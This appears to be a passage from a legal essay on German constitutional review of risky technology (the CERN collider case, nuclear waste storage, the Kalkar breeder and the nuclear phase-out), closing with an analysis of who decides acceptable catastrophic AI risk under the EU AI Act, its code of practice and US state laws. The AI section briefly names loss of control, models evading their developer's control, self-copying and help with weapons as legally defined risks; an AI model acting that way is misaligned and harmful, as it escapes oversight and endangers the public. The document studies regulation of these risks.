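One can read the CERN decision simply as a rule against wild speculation. This reading fits the judges' reasons best, and it fits the physics. High-energy particles from space have been hitting the atmosphere for billions of years. According to an estimate on the Karlsruhe research institute KIT's page about the collider's safety, it would take about a million such colliders to match the number of collisions that nature has already caused on Earth. Dense objects such as neutron stars would also not exist if tiny black holes could destroy them. The complainant didn't explain why these observations don't settle the matter, which a complainant must do to be taken seriously.

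A more critical reading is that the Court trusted the experts whose work was under challenge. The judges held that the government may rely on well-established scientific knowledge and that choosing between scientific camps is the executive's task. The government had relied on the majority of physicists, and the best-known safety reports came from CERN itself. In a later ruling on the collider, quoted in Live Science's *Atom Smasher Won't Create Planet-Eating Black Hole, Court Says*, a German court gave CERN's 2003 and 2008 reports as its reason for considering a danger impossible. The government was hardly neutral either, since it helped pay for the collider.

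Lübbert (2008), in *Das LHC-Projekt am CERN*, examined the black-hole question for the Bundestag's research service, which is independent of CERN. The argument from cosmic rays doesn't depend on trusting CERN either, because astronomers can check it with observations that don't involve the collider. One of the dissenting scientists, the Tübingen theoretical chemist Rössler (2011), listed the Constitutional Court among the bodies to which he had submitted his *Summary of My Scientific Results on the LHC-Induced Danger to the Planet*. But according to the Court, even the minority who thought a disaster possible claimed only that nobody had yet disproved their models.

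The decision supports both readings. The complaint was weak enough to fail before any court that demanded reasons. But if the danger were new, even someone with a stronger case would struggle to pass the judges' test. She would need arguments that the field accepts as competent, and in a young field most of the competent people may work for the organisations she is challenging. She may also have no evidence like the neutron stars, which let outsiders check the insiders' answer. The Court required the state to gather the broadest possible information and assess the risk responsibly, but not to use assessors who were independent of the project.

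### Whether judges should hold back

The best argument for leaving risk to the executive is expertise. Before the federal office licensed the Brunsbüttel store, it obtained reports on the site and the casks from two technical inspection bodies, on environmental effects from the Öko-Institut in Darmstadt, and on earthquakes from the federal geological institute. Three or five judges can't repeat that work, but they can find out whether anyone did it. The Wyhl judgment rests on this difference, and the CERN decision illustrates it, since no court could have settled a dispute about gravity by hearing witnesses.

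Speed is a weaker argument for letting agencies decide than it seems. An authority can respond to a new finding faster than a court can, and the Brunsbüttel suit took almost eleven years from the first claim to the final order. But the authority then spent about as long on the new application. Officials can act quickly when they choose to, but a plaintiff has few ways to hurry them.

One argument for letting agencies decide is that a single federal office can treat every waste store alike, whereas different courts may not. This has some force, because before 2008 the higher court in Lüneburg thought terrorist attacks fell outside the Atomic Energy Act, while the one in Munich thought they fell within it. But the executive was also divided. In 2003 the federal environment ministry counted measures against very rare accidents as part of the compulsory precaution, and some of the state authorities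 that supervised reactors disagreed. The Federal Administrative Court settled both disputes.

Critics of executive judgement can point out that officials learn much of what they know from the people they regulate. The CERN decision is the clearest example, because the collider's builders supplied the central evidence of its safety. Brunsbüttel is a less clear example, because the authority had commissioned outside reports. The plaintiff complained that the tests were old and the assumptions about attackers too mild. Secrecy made this worse, since he saw only a shortened version of the key study. The federal judges accepted that some details had to stay secret, but refused to deny him protection altogether for that reason. In a separate procedure, judges decide whether an authority may withhold its files.

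The other criticism is that a court which checks only whether the authority made its assessment properly will rarely stop anything. The Wyhl judgment and the Bavarian cases support this. Brunsbüttel is the best evidence against it, because the plaintiff got the licence overturned under the same limited test, without persuading any judge that his own estimate of the danger was right. He needed a specific gap in the assessment, a court willing to look for it and more than a decade. Limited review therefore works tolerably well against an authority that hasn't examined a known danger, but it offers almost nothing to a citizen who accepts that the authority has looked carefully and thinks it has chosen the wrong level of risk.

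## Whether parliament looks again: the breeder and the nuclear phase-out

Someone who thinks the authorities have accepted too much risk, but can't find a gap in their assessment, has to turn to parliament. The Constitutional Court relied on this recourse in 1978, when it left the legislature to reconsider nuclear power if circumstances changed. The Bundestag did so, first for the breeder and later for every reactor in the country.

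### The vote the Bundestag reserved for itself

By December 1978, four months after the Kalkar ruling, the governing coalition of Social Democrats and liberal Free Democrats was divided over the reactor. Marth reports that six Free Democrats intended to vote against further construction, and agreed to abstain only after three ministers from their own party indicated that they would resign. On 14 December the Bundestag approved the government's energy programme, including further construction of the reactor, but reserved the right to decide later whether the reactor could start operating.

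The Bundestag had thus promised an explicit vote on breeders, which the Münster judges had wanted but the Constitutional Court hadn't required. Marth attributes the pressure for it to a divided coalition and gives the duty to re-examine no role.

The Bundestag set up an inquiry commission of seven deputies and eight outside experts to prepare the decision. In 1980 the commission accepted breeder development for research purposes, provided that the SNR-300 was at least as safe as a modern pressurised water reactor, the usual type of conventional reactor. It also asked for two studies.

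One study examined whether the power surge known as the Bethe-Tait accident could release more than the 370 megawatt-seconds the plant had to withstand. The Karlsruhe nuclear research centre reviewed the literature and found that even a pessimistic estimate was below 100 megawatt-seconds. The centre was not impartial, since Germany's breeder project had begun there in 1960. The physicist Hans Bethe, who had made the original calculation with a colleague in 1956, was a more credible source. He wrote to the commission that the 1956 paper had been "far too conservative" and that he had great confidence in the Karlsruhe group.

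The other study compared the SNR-300 with the conventional reactor Biblis B. Germany's reactor safety institute, the GRS, found that even the worst accident at Kalkar would kill nobody through acute radiation and would cause only about a tenth as many late illnesses as the worst accident at a conventional plant. A parallel group of critical scientists expected more late illnesses than at a conventional plant and a much larger contaminated area, but gave no probabilities. Much of the gap came from the critics' assumptions. They treated alpha radiation as five times more harmful than under the international standard and assumed that people would take in ten times as much plutonium, which together multiply the estimated dose by fifty. Marth calls these assumptions extremely pessimistic and partly arbitrary, and says that without them the two results differ only slightly.

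Maas had demanded this kind of inquiry in 1977. Elected politicians heard both sides on how many people an accident might harm, and then had to take a position. On 23 September 1982, eleven of the commission's sixteen members recommended letting the reactor start. On 3 December the Bundestag agreed and lifted its reservation.

The governing coalition had broken up on 17 September, days before the commission voted, and in October the Free Democrats formed a new government with the Christian Democrats. In December most Social Democrats voted against a reactor that their own ministers had financed. In July Andreas von Bülow, then research minister, had defended an extra 120 million marks for advanced reactors. A few months later, out of office, he wanted to mothball the SNR-300. The commission's findings can't explain that reversal, since they favoured the reactor.

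### How a state ministry stopped the reactor

The Bundestag's vote removed a political obstacle but did not grant a permit. The states license nuclear plants on behalf of the federation. In North Rhine-Westphalia, the Social Democrats won an absolute majority in May 1985, the month construction ended. Friedhelm Farthmann, who had approved about a dozen partial permits for the plant as a minister, now led the party's deputies in the state parliament and warned against lighting "this hellfire".

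Each partial permit requires a preliminary positive assessment of the whole plant, so that no one partly builds a reactor that could never be licensed. The state ministry last gave that assessment in October 1985. In April 1986 a reactor at Chernobyl exploded, and that summer the responsible minister, Reimut Jochimsen, told a press conference that he could no longer give the assessment. He cited similarities with Chernobyl, doubts about the calculations for the power surge, and technical faults found during testing.

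The official safety advisers examined the first point in 1987 and found that the two reactors differed in nearly every important respect. Foreign experts told the advisers that the experts' own countries treated the power surge as a residual risk. The head of the regional technical inspection body had already written that there was no safety reason not to start the plant and that the decision was political.

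Marth regards the ministry's objections as pretexts. He had worked on the project, which may have biased his account, and the plant did have problems. Sodium had caught fire on the roof of the reactor building in November 1984, and a measuring device had broken during the tests. But his main point is hard to dismiss. The ministry had approved the design in October 1985 and rejected it nine months later, and the biggest change in between was in the public's view of nuclear accidents.

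In April 1988 the federal environment minister, Klaus Töpfer, ordered the state to follow his view of the earlier permits and to commission no more expert opinions on Chernobyl. The state sued, and on 22 May 1990 the Constitutional Court's Second Senate ruled for the federation. Under this decision, known as Kalkar II, the state deals with applicants and signs the permits, but the federation may at any time take over the judgment on the substance. The state must then obey a clear instruction, even one it considers unlawful, if it has had a chance to comment and the instruction isn't utterly irresponsible.

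The federation had won the case but still had no operating reactor. Its instructions could settle disputed points, but they couldn't make an unwilling ministry work quickly. The operator had applied in June 1983 for permission to store the fuel elements, and the ministry still hadn't decided in 1991. It kept commissioning new opinions, some from firms that needed months to learn the subject. Horst Sendler, a former president of the Federal Administrative Court, called this way of applying a statute "non-execution through execution".

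Keeping the idle plant ready cost 105 million marks a year, which the federal research ministry, three electricity companies and the manufacturer Siemens shared. On 20 March 1991 they agreed to stop paying. The estimate for the whole project in late 1982 was 6.5 billion marks, and adding the waiting costs brings the total close to seven billion.

The Bundestag had decided that the reactor could run, but a state ministry prevented it, and the people paying for it gave up. This is hard to reconcile with the rule that only the legislature may decide for or against nuclear power. The state government could reply that it had just won an election, that its leader had asked for a reassessment of breeders before the vote, and that section 7 left it free to refuse a licence. But the Constitutional Court had tied that freedom to the purposes of the Act, which then included promoting nuclear energy.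 A ministry that refused a licence because its party wanted to abandon nuclear power was taking a decision that belonged to the Bundestag.

Maas lost again in April 1984, when the administrative court in Düsseldorf dismissed his suits against every permit issued up to 1982. Although no judge in the case found his fears well founded enough to stop the reactor, a ministry's decision gave him the outcome he wanted.

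### The Social Democrats' case against plutonium

The Social Democrats no longer had the majority to change the law, so they also turned to the Constitutional Court. On 21 April 1988 their deputies asked it to declare several sections of the Atomic Energy Act incompatible with the right to life, so far as they allowed people to produce plutonium deliberately, separate it from spent fuel or use it for energy. A large enough group of deputies can request such a review even if there is no lawsuit.

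*Verfassungswidrige Plutoniumnutzung?* (Wagner 1989), a reply from the Karlsruhe research centre, sets out the critics' reasoning, which relied on the idea behind the duty to re-examine. They argued that parliament had opened the way to a plutonium cycle because of expectations that had since proved fundamentally wrong. In their view, the country needed plutonium neither for its energy supply nor for dealing with its waste, and using it was far too expensive. They concluded that no public interest justified the danger and that the state had to prohibit the cycle, since no amendment could make it safe enough.

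Wagner answered that conventional reactors also make plutonium and get 30 to 40 per cent of their energy from splitting it, so plutonium could not be unconstitutional if conventional reactors were lawful. This is a good argument against banning plutonium as a substance, but a weaker one against the application, which challenged separating plutonium and putting it into circulation, as the breeder required and conventional reactors did not.

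His reply on cost is better. If being uneconomic made a fuel unconstitutional, Germany would have had to give up its own coal, which cost about three times as much as imported coal. He also complained that the deputies hadn't seriously considered whether stricter rules would be enough. Above all, the deputies were asking judges to find parliament's forecast wrong, but the Kalkar ruling required judges to leave such forecasts to the political organs.

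Parliament was having the same dispute. One proposal printed by the Bundestag would have banned reprocessing and plutonium use and made the safety review of existing plants a permanent duty. Another Bundestag paper argued that the existing Act didn't support a move to a large-scale plutonium economy, much as the Münster judges had said ten years earlier. The parties behind such proposals lacked the votes to pass them until they won a federal election.

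### Out, back in and out again

A coalition of Social Democrats and Greens took office in 1998 and negotiated a phase-out with the electricity companies. The Act of 2002 gave each plant a remaining quantity of electricity, calculated from a working life of 32 years, and the plant had to close once it had produced that quantity. Owners could transfer unused quantities to other plants, normally newer ones, so the Act set no closing dates. According to the Bundesverfassungsgericht's *Judgment of the First Senate of 6 December 2016* (2016), the quantities together came to about 262 years of output from a single plant.

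A government of Christian Democrats and Free Democrats reversed course in 2010. It wanted to keep nuclear power until other sources could take over, and an amendment in force from 14 December extended the plants' lives by an average of twelve years. While the plan was still under discussion, the companies' proposal to pay into a fund under a contract with the government drew criticism. Junge Welt's *Atompläne* (2010) reported the Social Democrat Ulrich Kelber's complaint that this would sideline the Bundestag and improperly bind later parliaments. His concern was sound, because parliament's duty to re-examine the law means little if a government can accept money in return for giving up the right to change it.

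Opponents took the extension to the Constitutional Court. According to Wallrabenstein's press summary, *Kurzzusammenfassung zum Normenkontrollantrag gegen die KKW-Laufzeitverlängerung* (2011), 212 Social Democratic and Green deputies brought one application, which challenged both the content of the law and the way parliament had passed it. Greenpeace complained that the extension violated basic rights. Five states filed an application on 28 February 2011, arguing that the law had required the Bundesrat's consent because longer operation meant more years of licensing and supervision on the federation's behalf.

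Eleven days later, on 11 March, a tsunami struck Japan and three reactor cores melted at Fukushima. The German government suspended the extension within days. By August a new statute had cancelled the extra twelve years and set fixed closing dates for the first time. Parliament had overturned the extension before the judges could rule on it. In July 2018 the cabinet of one of the five states was dealing with the withdrawal of the states' joint application (Landesregierung Rheinland-Pfalz, *Rücknahme des gemeinsamen Antrags auf Durchführung eines abstrakten Normenkontrollverfahrens*, 2018).

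### Why parliament could refuse a risk it had accepted

This time the owners went to court. E.ON, RWE, the Swedish state company Vattenfall and the company that ran the Krümmel plant complained that the 2011 statute violated their property rights. They did not challenge the basic decision of 2002 to end nuclear power, but they argued that parliament had acted irrationally in 2011. At the end of 2010 it had considered the known residual risk acceptable for another twelve years, and a few months later it considered the same risk unacceptable, although nobody had discovered anything new about German reactors.

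The First Senate accepted the now almost unanimous view that Fukushima had revealed no new or greater danger in German plants, but it rejected the conclusion drawn from this. The Kalkar ruling had left the decision for or against nuclear power to the legislature, and the judges held that this decision is primarily political. Parliament may make it depend on whether society accepts the technology. It may therefore aim to remove the residual risk as fast as possible, even if only people's willingness to bear it has changed.

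This clarifies the duty that the 1978 judges placed on citizens. Maas had to bear the residual risk, but it doesn't follow that parliament must keep imposing it or that companies have a right to expose people to it.

The judges limited the argument from public feeling, but declined to say in general how much weight fear can carry. A serious interference with basic rights needs weighty reasons, based on dangers one can realistically recognise behind the fear. A mere wish to follow changed values will often not justify a sudden reversal of policy where people have invested in good faith. Nuclear power was different because an accident is extremely unlikely but could do enormous damage, so any assessment of the risk depends heavily on political judgment. Here, even an event that only makes people more aware of a known risk can count as a reason to change the law.

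Suppose, by contrast, that an accident at a foreign bakery made Germans afraid of bread ovens. On this reasoning, parliament could tighten the rules for ovens but would struggle to justify closing every bakery at once, because the ovens pose little real danger.

### What the owners could claim

Parliament could change its mind, but it might have to pay for doing so. The Senate held that the statute didn't expropriate anyone, because the state took nothing for itself. It then considered the owners' losses separately.

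The companies could claim nothing for the twelve extra years themselves. The government had granted them for reasons of energy and climate policy, and the companies had given nothing in return. Three months was also too short a time for anyone to build a business on the extra years.

The electricity quantities granted in 2002 had stronger protection. They had compensated the owners for losing their open-ended licences, and the government had promised undisturbed operation until the plants used them up. Taking them back early would have required a threat of serious harm to important public interests, and a changed political view of the risk wasn't enough. E.ON and a fourth company, EnBW, could still use all of their quantities while RWE and Vattenfall could not, and the judges found no good reason for the difference. The new shutdown dates gave Krümmel, partly owned by Vattenfall, about 27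 years of operation instead of 32. RWE was left with electricity rights from Mülheim-Kärlich, the permanently closed plant in the 1979 case. It had received them for dropping a damages claim against the state of Rhineland-Palatinate.

The two companies stood to lose between 81,000 and 88,000 gigawatt-hours, about eight and a half years of one plant's output. Because the 2002 allotment equalled 262 such years, sparing the companies this loss would have reduced public safety very little. The judges therefore ordered parliament to find a solution, such as longer operation or financial compensation, by 30 June 2018. They also required some settlement for owners whose investments, made in reliance on the 2010 extension, became worthless when it was reversed.

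This is a sensible division. Parliament might keep a technology it considered too dangerous if it had to pay companies for every year of operation it cancelled. But if it never had to pay, companies would have no reason to trust a negotiated phase-out, and the next one would be harder to negotiate.

### Whether the phase-out itself lacked practical reason

Supporters of nuclear power can use the wording of the Kalkar ruling to argue against the phase-out. Under the ruling, authorities may license a reactor only if serious damage appears practically impossible. If an accident is practically impossible, it is hard to see how much risk an earlier closure could remove. Yet in 2016 the Bundesverfassungsgericht called closing the plants twelve years sooner a very considerable reduction in risk.

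The cancelled extension amounted to about 180 years of output from one plant. If the chance of a severe accident is 1 in 100,000 per plant per year, the phase-out avoided about a 0.18 per cent chance of such an accident. At 1 in ten million, the strict end of Marburger's grey area, it avoided about a 0.0018 per cent chance. Whether the first figure is "considerable" depends on how bad the accident would be, but the second is difficult to describe that way. The judges held that parliament's aim was legitimate whatever the probability, and didn't choose between such figures.

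The critics also argue that electricity has to come from somewhere. *Ist der Atomausstieg verfassungswidrig?* (2018), a flyer from the association Nuklearia, praises nuclear power as constantly available, low in carbon dioxide and free of the air pollution that coal causes. Wagner had made a similar point about coal in 1989. When the Senate asked whether the 2011 statute was suited to its purpose, it did not consider the effects on electricity supply, because the statute was meant only to reduce nuclear risk. That is correct as a legal test, but it is a poor way to decide whether people end up safer. If closing a reactor means burning coal for another decade, the comparison should include the illnesses from the smoke, as Marburger had argued in defence of nuclear power.

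The critics have a reasonable case that the phase-out was bad policy, though that depends on what replaced the reactors. Their case that it was unconstitutional is much weaker. The Court had not required a numerical comparison of risks when it upheld parliament's 1959 decision to allow nuclear power, so it would have been inconsistent to require one for parliament's decision to end it.

### The duty to re-examine in practice

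No court ordered the Bundestag to look again in any of these episodes. A split coalition prompted it to do so in 1978, as did changes of government in 1998 and 2009 and the Fukushima disaster in 2011. In November 2022, because gas was scarce after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the Bundestag let the last three plants run past the end of the year, until 15 April 2023.

In 1988, deputies tried to use the duty to re-examine to force a change, but parliament's wide discretion prevented them. In 2016, the judges relied on the same discretion to defend parliament's decision to change its mind without any new findings. They also held that the Basic Law imposes no separate duty on the legislature to investigate the facts or give reasons for a statute. Parliament may therefore reconsider a dangerous technology thoroughly, as it did between 1979 and 1982, or within a few months, as it did in 2011.

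Politics worked quite well as a substitute because parties could win or lose elections over nuclear power, and because Chernobyl and Fukushima happened abroad, so Germans could learn from them without being the victims. Either condition may be missing for another technology. Deputies have little reason to reopen a settled question about a risk that few voters notice, and the first clear warning may be a disaster in Germany.

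The starting position for nuclear power is now the reverse of the one Maas faced. The 2002 Act ended the licensing of new commercial nuclear power stations, so building one, breeder or not, requires a new vote in the Bundestag. The decision of 1959 is a doubtful basis for licensing a fusion plant, because section 7 covers plants that produce, process or split nuclear fuel, whereas fusion joins light nuclei. An opinion printed by the Deutscher Bundestag describes five ways of writing the end of nuclear power into the Basic Law. Any of them would make the phase-out harder for a later parliament to reverse, since amending the constitution takes a two-thirds majority in both chambers.

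## Whether legislatures have authorised catastrophic AI risk

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that advanced AI systems cause or enable mass death or comparable harm. The main difficulty in applying the Kalkar ruling to it is that anyone with enough money and computer chips can train an advanced AI model in Germany without asking an authority, whereas nobody can build a new nuclear power station there today unless the Bundestag first changes the law. The Atomic Energy Act prohibited reactors without a licence, so Maas had a permit to challenge, and the judges could examine the statute behind it. Someone who fears an AI company usually has no such permit to challenge.

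Lawyers argue, mostly under EU law, about who may decide how much risk AI companies can impose. Some of their arguments closely resemble the essentiality doctrine, but they don't rely on the Kalkar ruling. Applying the ruling to AI is an analogy, and a German court might not accept every step.

### Looking for a permit

A few state acts help AI companies, such as granting building permission for a data centre. But the officials who grant it consider matters like noise and water, and they can't know which models the owner will train there in five years. A claim against such a permit would probably fail, as the 1978 suit over the coal-fired power station's excavation permit did.

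A better candidate for such an authorisation is the European Union's AI Act (*Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz*, 2024). As a regulation, it applies directly in every member state. According to its first recital, part of the official reasons, member states may not restrict the development, marketing and use of AI systems unless the Act expressly authorises them to. If the Bundestag banned the most powerful systems, a company could therefore argue that EU law overrode the ban. On this reading, the Act gives companies something close to a permit, because it takes away a national parliament's power to stop them.

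The argument is limited because a recital helps judges interpret an act but doesn't bind anyone by itself. This recital also refers to AI systems, while the Act has separate rules for the models inside them. The Act leaves some matters to the member states too, including national security and better protection for workers whose employers use AI.

Without a permit to challenge, a claimant can rely only on the state's duty to protect, which is much harder to enforce. In 1987, in a case about chemical weapons that American forces kept in Germany, the Constitutional Court held that it could find a breach only if the authorities had done nothing or their measures were wholly unsuitable or completely inadequate. The EU has passed a long and detailed law on AI, so a claimant would struggle to meet that test. She would also have to substantiate the danger, which the complainant in the CERN case failed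 to do. Maas did not have to prove that the reactor was dangerous before he could argue that parliament had decided too little.

### Whether the choice is essential

The Constitutional Court considered the decision on nuclear power essential, and therefore one for parliament, because of its far-reaching effects on citizens' freedom, equality and living conditions. The EU legislators described the risks of AI in similar terms. Article 3(65) of the AI Act defines systemic risk in terms of the most capable general-purpose models and their effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Recital 110 mentions help with chemical and biological weapons, loss of human control and models that copy themselves. Having described the risks this way, the legislators can hardly treat the question of how much risk is acceptable as a technical detail.

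But the definition covers much more than mass death. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) describes considerable tension over whether the rules should concentrate on extreme dangers or give equal weight to harm that is more likely now, such as violations of fundamental rights. The answer doesn't matter much for the essentiality doctrine, because both kinds of harm affect basic rights and either would be a reason for the legislature to decide.

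### What the EU legislators decided in 2024

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no rules for general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. On 17 September 2021 the Bundesrat (2021), which represents the German states, welcomed the proposal as the world's first legal framework for AI, but it could only give an opinion. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, the negotiators added rules for general-purpose models. In June 2024 the European Parliament and the Council, in which the national governments sit, adopted the Act.

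Under Article 51, a model poses systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this if training took more than 10^25 calculations. *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) reports that about 25 models had passed this threshold in 2025. The provider must notify the Commission and may argue that its model is an exception, but it doesn't have to wait for approval. Article 55 requires the provider to evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack.

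The EU legislators did quite a lot by the standard of the Kalkar ruling. They named the risks they had in mind and wrote duties to address them, whereas the Constitutional Court found a decision in favour of breeder reactors in a list of nuclear fuels and a phrase in the official reasons. The Court also held that legislators bear political responsibility for a statute's consequences, including those they don't list.

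Yet it is unclear what the legislators decided. The AI Act sets rules for providers that offer a powerful model in the EU. It presupposes that companies will build such models and so implies that they may, but legislators need never have voted on whether they should. In 1959 the Bundestag created a licensing system before Germany had a commercial reactor, whereas the EU legislators were regulating a product that, by Carey's figures, an estimated 100 million people were using by the end of 2023.

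Under the Constitutional Court's reasoning, implied acceptance of the risk would probably be enough. The Münster judges would have wanted an explicit decision, and their argument is stronger for AI than it was for breeder reactors, because the 1959 Act at least expressly promoted nuclear power and included a procedure for refusing a particular plant.

### A duty without a level

Section 7 of the Atomic Energy Act required every necessary precaution according to the latest science. The Federal Constitutional Court derived a principle of "the best possible protection against dangers and risks" from this wording and the Act's protective purpose. The AI Act is vaguer. Article 55, as quoted in *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025), ties model evaluation to the "state of the art" but sets no such standard for the duty to mitigate the risks.

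Suppose a provider uses the best available tests and finds that its model can help a biology student make a dangerous virus. It adds a filter that blocks nine out of ten such requests. The provider has evaluated the model properly and mitigated the risk, but the Act doesn't specify whether the provider must also block the remaining requests.

A judge could try to fill this gap as the Constitutional Court did in 1978. Article 1 of the AI Act lists protecting health, safety and fundamental rights among the Act's purposes, so a judge could infer that the greater the possible harm from a disaster, the lower its probability must be. That reading is reasonable, but it would still not specify how low the probability must be.

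The Act goes further for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or policing. Article 9(5) requires the provider to ensure that the residual risk of each hazard and of the whole system is judged acceptable (*Acceptable Misalignment*, 2026). In *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) criticised an earlier draft on the same grounds as Marburger had criticised nuclear law. They thought it unworkable to require companies to reduce risk "as far as possible" without considering what is reasonable. They also wanted detailed guidance or involvement from regulators, and meaningful input from the people affected, because judging a risk acceptable involves values. The Act's high-risk rules depend on a system's use, so they don't set a limit for a powerful model itself.

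The problem isn't peculiar to Europe. According to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), no major framework has defined acceptable risk in measurable terms.

### What developers decide under the code

Article 56 provides for a code of practice to make the duties more concrete. Experts appointed by the Commission drafted the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* with about a thousand interested parties, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote its chapter on safety and security. In their statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the experts call the code voluntary and the chapter one way of complying with the Act. Companies have a good reason to sign, because regulators will assume that those following the code are complying.

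The chapter always requires a company to examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The company must also look for other risks. For each risk, it works out how harm could come about, tests the model and estimates the probability and severity. It then compares the result with risk tiers it defined beforehand. If the risk is too high, the company must add safeguards and repeat the process before releasing the model.

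Each company sets its own limit, as CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, points out. One might hold back a model once it can guide a biology graduate through part of the work on a known pathogen, while another might wait until the model can guide a complete beginner through all of it. Both can comply with the code, provided they fixed their tiers in advance and can justify them.

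Fixing the tiers early stops a company from relaxing them when a profitable release is due, but the company can still choose lenient ones at the start. In nuclear law, a company proposed a reactor and a public authority decided whether it was safe enough. Under the code, the company makes the first judgment, and the Commission can only respond. Article 93 lets the Commission demand stronger safeguards or, if necessary, have a model withdrawn. So the executive may end up setting the acceptable level of risk case by case, after companies have set it first.

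The public would find it hard to follow either decision. According to CSET, companies have to publish summaries of their safety documents only if a model could pose more risk than those already on the market, and only as far as needed to assess or reduce that risk. This is a serious weakness, because voters can't hold anyone responsible for a level of risk they can't discover.

Benda wanted the legislature at least to settle who sits on expert committees and how they work. Article 56 does little of this. Martin Ebers argues in *When Guidance Becomes Overreach* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) that the article only vaguely authorises the Commission's AI Office to invite participants, so the drafting had no structured rules, transparency or democratic safeguards. He also notes that a regulation governs the procedure of the standards bodies that normally fill in the technical details of EU product law.

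### The EU's own rule on essential decisions

EU law has a rule that closely resembles the essentiality doctrine. Under Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU, legislators can authorise the Commission to supplement or amend a law, but only in its non-essential elements. The Austrian regulator RTR says these delegated acts are particularly useful where technology calls for a quick and flexible response. The law must define the objectives, content, scope and duration of the power, much as Article 80 of Germany's Basic Law requires.

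The EU's Court of Justice applied the distinction in a 2012 judgment (case C-355/10). The Council had issued rules on guarding the sea borders as a mere supplement to existing law. These rules let border guards stop and search ships and detain people on board. The court annulled the rules because such powers involved political choices and could interfere so much with fundamental rights that the legislature had to decide on them.

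In *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), sent to the responsible vice-president of the Commission, politicians who had negotiated the AI Act cited this judgment against a draft of the code. The draft left companies free to ignore many risks to fundamental rights and democracy. The negotiators called it undemocratic for a code to narrow a legal text that legislators had agreed. Some of them still thought the final version narrowed the Act, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*.

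Ebers criticised the same draft for going too far by requiring companies to have outsiders assess a model before release, when the Act requires only that they test it themselves. The Commission can give a code general validity through an implementing act, a measure for carrying out a law. But such a measure may not add anything to the law, even on non-essential matters.

The politicians wanted a stricter code and Ebers a narrower one, but both objections rest on the principle that legislators must make substantive changes themselves. The Commission may therefore struggle to impose a strict limit on catastrophic risk. Companies can decline to follow the code while it remains voluntary, and Meta announced in 2025 that it wouldn't sign. If the Commission made a stricter code binding, a company could argue that the Commission had exceeded its powers.

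The acceptable probability of a disaster looks like an essential element by the 2012 standard, since it involves a political choice and the right to life. But Article 290 probably doesn't help much, because it limits what the legislators can delegate to the Commission, and the AI Act formally gives companies no power to make law. The Act requires companies to mitigate risks without setting an acceptable level of risk. This can be worse in substance than delegation, because the European Parliament can object to a delegated act but cannot veto a company's risk tiers. Carey also criticises the Act for leaving key decisions about systemic risk to the companies that create that risk.

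The Commission does have one important delegated power, which is to change the 10^25 threshold as technology advances (Article 51(3)). If it raised the threshold a hundredfold, no model below the new threshold would be presumed to pose systemic risk. A change of that size would partly determine which dangers the Act covers, though it may look like a technical update.

Germany's own draft law implementing the EU AI Act doesn't settle how much catastrophic risk Germans must bear. The 2025 draft, examined in a Weizenbaum Institute policy paper, makes the Federal Network Agency the central enforcement authority. The agency would supervise many AI systems, but the European Commission supervises the largest models.

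### American states and the White House accord

California's legislature came closer to naming a level of risk. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. These include a model helping with weapons of mass destruction or evading its developer's control. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that describes the thresholds they use.

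Maas wanted the Bundestag to decide how unlikely a deadly accident had to be. California has set how deadly an incident must be for its law to apply, but lets developers decide what probability is acceptable. They can choose badly without breaking the law, as long as they are honest about their choice and keep their promises.

In June 2025 New York's legislature passed a bill with a stricter rule. It would have prohibited a large developer from releasing a model if doing so created an "unreasonable risk" of at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or a billion dollars in damage. That term is as open as "necessary precaution" in the Atomic Energy Act, and regulators and judges could have decided what it meant. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a version much closer to California's, which relies on developers' published frameworks. That version takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's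 *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

No legislature took part in the White House accord of 29 September 2026. The Associated Press (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, reported that the president and the heads of six technology companies had signed it. In the voluntary accord, the companies promise internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. An auditor can check whether a company keeps to its limits, but under a promise of self-policing the company chooses those limits.

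American law has no essentiality doctrine, so none of this makes the accord unlawful. But by the Kalkar ruling's standard, the accord is the weakest answer to the question of who decides. A president has a democratic mandate, as the German government did in 1978, but the Constitutional Court still required a statute for general rules that deeply affect citizens' rights. Ulrich Kelber's complaint about the German government's planned contract with the nuclear companies also applies here, because an agreement between the executive and an industry can leave out the legislature.

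### The case for express permission

Some people want the legislature to prohibit the most dangerous AI systems until it has expressly allowed them. Their best argument is that parliament may otherwise act too late. If a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can keep a copy and no parliament can recall it. The Münster judges' fear of irreversible commitments is therefore much better founded for published models than for breeder reactors, where it proved partly mistaken because Germany did abandon the SNR-300.

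A public vote would also show who was responsible, because legislators would have to say openly that they accepted a possibility of mass death in return for medicines or economic growth. Matthijs Maas's *Paths Untaken* (2022) describes how a legal perspective concerned with the long-term future might favour delaying or even forgoing such AI if it is as dangerous as some have suggested.

An AI law could require separate approvals for a large training run, for use inside the company and for release, much like the partial permits for reactors. Developers often can't tell what a model can do until they have trained it. Separate approvals would address this problem, which reactors didn't pose.

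The hardest part of writing a licensing law is deciding which AI systems need permission. Dangerous models are harder for officials to recognise than reactors because they look much like harmless ones. The computation used to train a model is easy to measure, but Carey points out that the EU's threshold may exclude dangerous models and include harmless ones. Developers can also improve a model by letting it compute longer when it answers, which a threshold based on training computation doesn't capture well. The law would need another test for models that turn out to be more capable than expected.

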